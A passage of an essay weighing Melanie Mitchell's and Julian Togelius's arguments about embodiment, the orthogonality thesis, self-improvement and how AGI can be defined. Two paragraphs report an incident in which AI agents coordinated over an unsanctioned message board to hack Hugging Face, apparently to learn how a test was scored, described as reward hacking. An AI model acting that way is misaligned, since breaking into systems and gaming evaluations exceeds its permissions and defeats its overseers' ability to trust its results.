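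From there she moves to the machines that worry Bostrom and Russell. Her reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Human thinking depends on the body, on emotions and on culture.
2. Human intelligence therefore seems to be a tightly integrated system, and it is not clear that anyone could separate its parts.
3. So nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" that works without the rest.
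4. Stories about a superintelligence that lacks basic common sense therefore rest on a mistaken picture of intelligence.

The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Psychologists and neuroscientists study creatures with bodies, so they could hardly have found a mind without one. Human faculties come as a package, but this does not show that a machine's must. Every person who does long division also gets hungry and bored, but a pocket calculator can do it without hunger or boredom. Mitchell could answer that long division is a narrow skill and that a general mind might be different. She came close to saying this at a Santa Fe workshop in March 2021. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), she warned against assuming that traits such as curiosity and cooperation are mere quirks of human design.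 They might be "convergent design features" that any generally intelligent system needs to some degree. If true, this would fill the gap in the argument, but she offers it only as a possibility that nobody should rule out too quickly.

The reviewer on LessWrong finds this the weakest part of the paper and accuses Mitchell of committing the third fallacy she describes, by assuming that a machine's intelligence must resemble a person's because the two share a name. The reviewer also treats the body as extra computing power, worth a factor of 100 at most, which engineers could add. This reply is weaker, because embodied cognition is a claim about where concepts come from, and more processors do not obviously supply them. A commenter under the review gives a better reason to think bodies matter. A child who pushes a block and then doesn't push it can compare the results, and so learns about cause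 and effect more cleanly than by watching thousands of hours of video. The commenter adds that a machine could learn the same lessons with a robot arm or a good simulation, without anything like a human body.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, go further and hold that general intelligence does not need a body. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a passage arguing that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. But Hawking is a poor test, because he grew up with a working body and embodied cognition is partly a theory about how people acquire their concepts.

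Mitchell's position has softened. She told Nordell (2025), in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, that a machine without a body might never achieve robust and morally thoughtful intelligence, but that nobody knows yet. By March 2026, she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence needs a body. She still thinks a body makes learning more efficient, and she told Nordell that language models train on about 5,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of ten. This is good evidence that models learn differently from children, but weak evidence about what they can eventually learn, since companies have been willing to pay for the extra words.

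### Can a machine be clever and want only paperclips?

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal". His example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources to do it. Russell imagines a machine told to return carbon dioxide to its old level, which it does by getting rid of the people. Mitchell objects that both machines are supposed to be brilliant yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted these outcomes.

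Defenders of the thesis reply that the machine could understand it and still not care. A con artist, for example, understands what the victim wants and uses that knowledge against them. The LessWrong reviewer agrees that a dangerous paperclip maximiser would need a fairly accurate model of the world, including people, but denies that it would have to adopt human values. In the comments, the reviewer gives the example of a chess program that protects its pawns at all costs instead of its king. It could look as far ahead as a normal chess program while pursuing a goal that seems silly to us.

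This answers Mitchell's objection as she states it, because a system can know what people want without wanting it. However, the chess program shows only that ability and goal can be separate in a narrow system, and nobody has a general superintelligence on which to check. In describing her first fallacy, Mitchell warns against reasoning from narrow systems to general ones.

Bostrom's thesis is also only about what is possible, not about whether anyone will build a paperclip maximiser or whether one would arise by accident. The reviewer suggests that Mitchell would have done better to argue that such a machine is unlikely, because developers train AI on human writing and the AI would pick up some human values from it. That is a reasonable argument about which goals machines will probably have, but Bostrom's thesis could be true even if the argument is right. The thesis does not need a single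 scale of intelligence either, despite the word "level". Someone who rejects the scale can say that any collection of abilities could be combined with any goal, and the worry about paperclips would remain.

### Intelligence as something to turn up

Mitchell returned to these questions in an essay for the journal *Science* in March 2024, this time criticising the scale itself. She writes that many AI researchers think of intelligence as optimisation, so that an agent is more intelligent the better it pursues a reward or goal. Her example is the definition behind universal intelligence. Developers also train AI by optimisation. AlphaGo learned to win games, and GPT-4 learned to predict the next word. On this view, it is natural to expect that a machine could optimise its own software and improve itself repeatedly.

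Mitchell contrasts this with what she reports as the view of most cognitive scientists, that intelligence has no single scale and cannot be "arbitrarily dialed up and down". She cites no survey to support "most", and a psychologist might accept only one of these two claims. Height can be measured on a single scale, but nobody can increase it at will. Someone who works with *g* could say the same of intelligence, at least among people. The view that intelligence mixes general and specialised abilities does fit the leading psychometric models, so Mitchell may well be right about her colleagues. But she doesn't say how many of them would reject a single scale and how many would reject only the idea that intelligence can be adjusted at will.

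The Santa Fe workshop gives some idea of how much experts disagree about what intelligence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined it as knowing what to do when you don't know what to do, and did not count animals as intelligent if they perform a task without understanding it. David Krakauer, the institute's president, was willing to call a system intelligent if it was competent in a narrow domain. When experts agree so little about what intelligence is, a majority against one way of measuring it would not mean much.

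Mitchell doubts that machines could easily improve their own intelligence. If human-level intelligence needs many abilities working together, and a society and culture to support them, she infers that a machine's intelligence probably won't have easy access to its own software, just as people cannot readily re-engineer their brains or genes to make themselves cleverer.

The comparison with people is weak. Nobody can copy a human brain, change the copy and test it, but engineers write the code that trains an AI model, and a model that can program can edit that code. Nobody fully understands the billions of numbers that training produces, so a model could not make itself more intelligent just by editing them. It could still try many changes to the training and keep those that worked, which is much of what human researchers do. Mitchell also points out that humanity has raised its effective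 intelligence through computers, schools and libraries. Machines could improve in a similar way, with many copies building tools for one another. Her argument gives a reason to expect self-improvement to be slower and messier than adjusting a single setting, but not to expect it to stop.

Xu (2024), in *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"*, disputes Mitchell's essay from within the small research community that worked on AGI before it became fashionable. Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University who translated the essay into Chinese, says that "general" always meant "general-purpose" rather than built for one problem, and that AGI is not the same as superintelligence. He accepts that an individual's abilities depend on its body, but argues that a system could still have a general way of learning even if everything it learned came through one particular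 body. He adds that any theory of intelligence that covers humans, animals and possible aliens has to leave out biological detail on purpose.

Xu also thinks that the paperclip story does not apply to AGI, because an AGI should have many goals, learn what they mean from its surroundings and balance them with limited resources. This apparent support for Mitchell is reassuring only if developers build that kind of system, because a powerful machine with one fixed goal would be just as dangerous if it didn't count as AGI under Xu's definition.

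### Tasks and jobs

In her *Yale Review* essay, Mitchell extends her criticism of the first fallacy from general intelligence to professions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell's explanation is that tests measure separate tasks, such as classifying an image, while a job requires someone to see how the tasks fit together and adapt to the unexpected.

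The Remote Labor Index partly answers this objection. A freelance project usually combines many tasks, so progress on the index is harder to dismiss than a high score on a reading test. But AI still falls short on nearly three projects in five, and clients provide a brief, whereas employees often have to work out what needs doing. In Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean tests and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap so far include simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

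## Togelius on whether "intelligence" and "AGI" can be defined

Mitchell wants better tests of intelligence, but Togelius doubts that anyone has said clearly enough what such tests should measure. He studied philosophy and psychology before turning to AI, and now works mostly on AI for games, including programs that generate *Super Mario Bros* levels. He has criticized the terms "intelligence" and "AGI" in blog posts since 2020 and in a short book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

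### Angels and pencils

In 2020 Togelius wrote that concepts of intelligence seem to be "either well-defined or relevant", but never both. Universal intelligence is precisely defined, but nobody can compute it, and he thinks people would score rather low on it. Psychologists can measure *g*, but he says it explains almost nothing and applies only to people. He compares debates about superintelligence to medieval philosophers' debates about how much space angels take up, which involved some of the best minds of the time but were a word game to someone who doesn't believe in angels.

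The comparison will mostly persuade people who already reject the concept. Engineers could calculate the speed a moon rocket would need long before anyone built one, because they could specify what it had to do. It therefore matters whether anyone can be that specific about superintelligence, which Togelius tries to do.

Togelius starts from the usual argument for an intelligence explosion, that a machine intelligent enough to improve itself would become better at improving itself. To make this work, he defines intelligence as "whatever is needed to make AI". Leonard Read pointed out in his 1958 essay *I, Pencil* that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because the skills and materials are spread across the world. AI needs far more of both. Togelius counts 2.5 million lines of code in TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks, and 28 million in the core of the Linux operating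 system, written by about 14,000 developers. AI also needs chip factories and mines. By this definition, intelligence is all of civilisation, and the explosion is already under way, since society keeps making tools that help it make better AI. Togelius agrees that the definition is silly, but says nobody has a better one.

A better reply is that the people who improve AI models don't mine rare earths or write operating systems either, and a program that did their job could use the same chips and software. Togelius is probably right that improving one layer, such as the neural network, can achieve only so much while the others stay the same. But the argument is about skill at AI research, which is much narrower than the abilities of a whole civilisation.

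### One word for two properties

In an April 2023 post, Togelius asks whether the video game Elden Ring is an existential risk to humanity. The game is violent and takes up about 50 gigabytes. It can read and write files on millions of computers and communicate over the internet, and nobody entirely understands how it works. Since nobody thinks it will kill everyone, Togelius asks why a distant relative of GPT-4 should be more worrying. He says "Because it's AI" is a bad answer, since AI is the name of a research field whose products have little in common.

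Togelius objects to the usual answer that future systems will be intelligent. If someone uses "intelligence" both for a property a system has, such as passing exams, and for one that might be dangerous, such as deceiving people, the exam results start to look like evidence of danger. Togelius would ban the word and ask which systems can improve themselves, which can trick people and which want anything at all. He doubted that anyone could make the case for danger using only "concrete capabilities observed in actual software".

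*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. This meets part of Togelius's request, because it concerns actual software and can be described without the word "intelligence". But the agents were apparently trying to learn how OpenAI scored a test, which is far short of taking over the world.

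Togelius and five co-authors read the incident differently in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi et al., 2026). They argue that the agents had no intentions and so could not "go rogue". They call it reward hacking, in which a system performs a task in a way its designers did not intend, and point out that even Roomba vacuum cleaners do this. They blame OpenAI for removing many safeguards and leaving the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. They may well be right about the blame, but Togelius had asked for capabilities, and breaking into another company's computers is a capability whether or not the software intended anything.

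### Is a fuzzy concept good enough?

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that intelligence is a coherent and useful concept even without a sharp definition. People's abilities tend to go together; for example, scores on the maths and verbal halves of the SAT, the American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72. Much of the progress in AI has come from more data and computation, which improve many abilities at once, so it makes sense to think of a general ability there too.

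One rejoinder is that people's abilities occur together because human brains share a basic design. Nearly everyone can see, remember, talk and move around. AI systems vary much more, and there is no good answer to whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. A "football quotient" that added up skills such as dribbling and shooting would describe human players decently. It would be a poor description of GPT-4, which would probably ace a written exam on football but could not play, or of a trained monkey, which might control the ball but fail the exam.

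This reply was stronger when AI systems differed more. Most leading systems are now general-purpose models, and Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, about as high as the correlation between sections of the SAT. So Alexander's fuzzy concept works fairly well for comparing language models. It gives less support to the step that bothers Togelius, because benchmark correlations are weak evidence about abilities that no benchmark covers.

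In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the argument without the word "intelligence", in an analysis that Togelius calls his favourite. His version needs only two abilities, G and H. A system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with more G. H is an ability that people care about and that rises with G. Neither has to be intelligence. G could be skill at AI research, for example, and H skill at hacking.

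Togelius predicted that arguments for catastrophe would "dissolve" once people stopped using vague words, but this argument becomes a dispute about facts, as an article he co-authored shows. In that article, Hattiangadi and colleagues respond to a forecast by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that progress will then accelerate dramatically. They argue that progress also depends on hardware, data and training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck, and perhaps on future discoveries in cognitive science.

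These are good reasons to doubt the date. But the article concludes that any rational estimate of the risk should be "minuscule". That doesn't follow from uncertainty about bottlenecks, because nobody knows whether the bottlenecks will hold. Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people don't know how to. But AI has already solved problems that its builders could not, including Erdős's unit distance problem.

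### Mass, colour and jokes

In August 2023 Togelius took a gentler approach and compared intelligence with several other quantities. They differ in whether they have a limit and in what they allow people to rank:

| Quantity | Limit | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | None | One order for everything, whatever it is made of |
| Computing speed | Set by the physics of the machine | Unreliable across machines, because the same number can mean different things |
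| Speed in a direction | Not specified | Only among things going the same way, since going north rules out going south |
| Colour | A maximum for each component | No single order |
| Volume | None | One order, from multiplying the lengths |
| Funniness | Apparently some limit | A rough order that varies with the audience |

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion tend to assume that intelligence is something like mass. Togelius thinks this is unlikely, because mass has a simple definition that does not depend on any organism or machine, and nobody has found such a definition of intelligence that matches how people use the word.

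Volume is more promising, since it allows for many abilities and still gives one number, but it needs better measurements than anyone has. The two minds from the discussion of Kelly, one scoring 90 and 40 and the other 60 and 60, tie at 3,600 when their scores are multiplied. If the test writer had added ten points to every score, the first mind would lead by 5,000 to 4,900. Multiplying makes sense only if each ability is measured on a scale with a true zero, as length is, and test scores usually don't have one.

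Funniness is the comparison that fits least well with the idea of a vastly superior mind. People can agree that one comedian is funnier than another and still be unable to imagine a joke that scores 100 when the best they have heard scores 10. But funniness depends on taste, whereas the validity of a proof does not, and neither do the results of the abilities that worry people most, such as hacking.

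Togelius uses the comparison with mass to answer a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), which turns arguments against superintelligence into arguments that no machine could be very large. He finds the jokes clever but says they rely on intelligence being the same sort of thing as mass. They don't need that much, because size isn't a single quantity either. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus but usually weighs less, yet a container ship is bigger than both by any measure. So the parody works against Kelly's claim that many dimensions make "smarter than humans" meaningless, but less well against Togelius, who mainly complains that nobody has said what the dimensions are.

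### A definition that moves

In his book, Togelius looks for a definition of intelligence in psychology, animal research and computer science, and finds problems in each field, which Amore (2025) summarises in *Julian Togelius, Artificial General Intelligence*. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory seems too narrow, because it leaves out dealing with other people and managing one's own body. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is broader but lacks scientific rigour, and some of its intelligences may be peripheral. General intelligence could plausibly be defined as the capacity to solve all possible problems, but nobody can test a system on all of them in all possible environments. Researchers can test how well a system learns, but their tests tend to measure something much narrower than general intelligence.

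Concepts of AGI vary just as much. Some people expect it to do new tasks without training, while others expect it to learn them. It might think like a person or like an alien, have a body or not, and consist of one agent or many. It might also be a set of software services that can do anything a trained person could do remotely, which Togelius calls "clippy on steroids" after Microsoft's old office assistant.

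Togelius settles for using "AGI" to mean systems that are "significantly more generally capable" than the AI of the day. In *Artificial General Intelligence (the book) is here!*, published the day the book came out, Togelius (2024) called AGI "a confused and confusing idea". Two days later, in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) called it "a useless, even misleading concept".

Even so, the book describes two promising routes to more general AI. One is to train large models on unlabelled data, mostly by having them predict the next piece of text. The other is open-ended learning, in which some programs keep generating harder problems and others learn to solve them. Togelius can consistently describe these routes without defining AGI, just as an engineer can make cars faster without defining the fastest possible car. However, to call one system "more generally capable" than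 another, he needs some way to compare how much they can do, which requires at least a list of tasks, though not a single scale.

AI in 2026 surely meets his definition if "the day" means September 2024, but no system can ever meet it if "the day" always means the present. Togelius's own *Advice for young researchers* (2026) provides some of the evidence for the first reading. He recalls that two years earlier AI agents were mediocre at coding and terrible at maths, and writes that they are now "in some senses, superhuman at both". An agent can take a research idea and return a finished paper. In his experience the paper is solid, badly written and "quite boring", but it would once have been a respectable first paper for a PhD student.

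Togelius has not announced that AGI is here, and six days before that post he and his co-authors called the expectation that companies will soon achieve it "baseless". They seem to use AGI there to mean machines more intelligent than people, a much higher standard than the one in his book. He has used one term for two things, as he accused others of doing with "intelligence". NYU's undated notice *AGI's ETA* reports that he calls AGI a convenient fiction and worries more about a society that hands so much thinking to AI that it leaves "very little room for human excellence".

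He has also suggested a practical test. NYU's *How games teach AI to learn for itself* quotes him as saying that a system able to play the top hundred games on a list such as Steam's with some proficiency would be "something akin to general intelligence". AI does not seem close to passing it. Smith's *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games* reports that Togelius regards coding as a "well-behaved game" with clear rules, while video games demand adaptability and real-time decisions. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, such failures alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

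Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a related test, depend heavily on the software around the model. The test puts agents in unfamiliar interactive environments where they have to work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Togelius wrote in 2020 that it is notoriously hard to separate an agent from the world, and in this case counting the adapter as part of the agent raises the score by about 37 points.

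### Are people general?

Togelius suggests in his book that a researcher on animal minds would see human intelligence as one more odd set of abilities that evolved for a particular niche. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, turn this into an argument against AGI. They argue that if people aren't general, a machine that matches people isn't general either. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are fairly easy to write play much better.

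Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer), could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

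The fraction is tiny. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2<sup>1024</sup> rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer, a number with 309 digits. But almost all of those rules are patternless, and no machine could do better than look up the answers in a table. If generality required mastering them, nothing could be general. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop can also compute anything computable, so this ability cannot be what makes people intelligent. A useful standard would measure how many worthwhile things a mind can learn in a reasonable time.

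Goldfeder and colleagues propose roughly that. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They admit they have not defined "useful". They would also need to decide how to score a system that learns mathematics quickly and cooking slowly, which again raises the problem of how to weight different tasks.

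### Other places to put the bar

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Togelius objects that once machines do a job cheaply, the job becomes less valuable and people find new work, as they did when machines took over most farming. A language model sent back to the distant past would be of little use, because it could not milk cows or bring in the harvest. This is a good objection, but a fixed list of jobs from a stated year would deal with it. Togelius also finds it preposterous that a machine could be better at whatever work people invent in response to it, but his conclusion follows only if people learn the new work faster than the machine does.

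In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They test it on ten broad abilities based on CHC, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Equal weights are easy to understand, but psychologists have not shown that they are right. Togelius's complaint that CHC leaves out social and bodily skills also applies here.

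Four months later, Chen and colleagues declared in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous quotes their conclusion that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made similar claims about GPT-6 Astra, though AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Hendrycks and Chen could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI, because only Hendrycks requires the abilities of a well-educated adult in every area.
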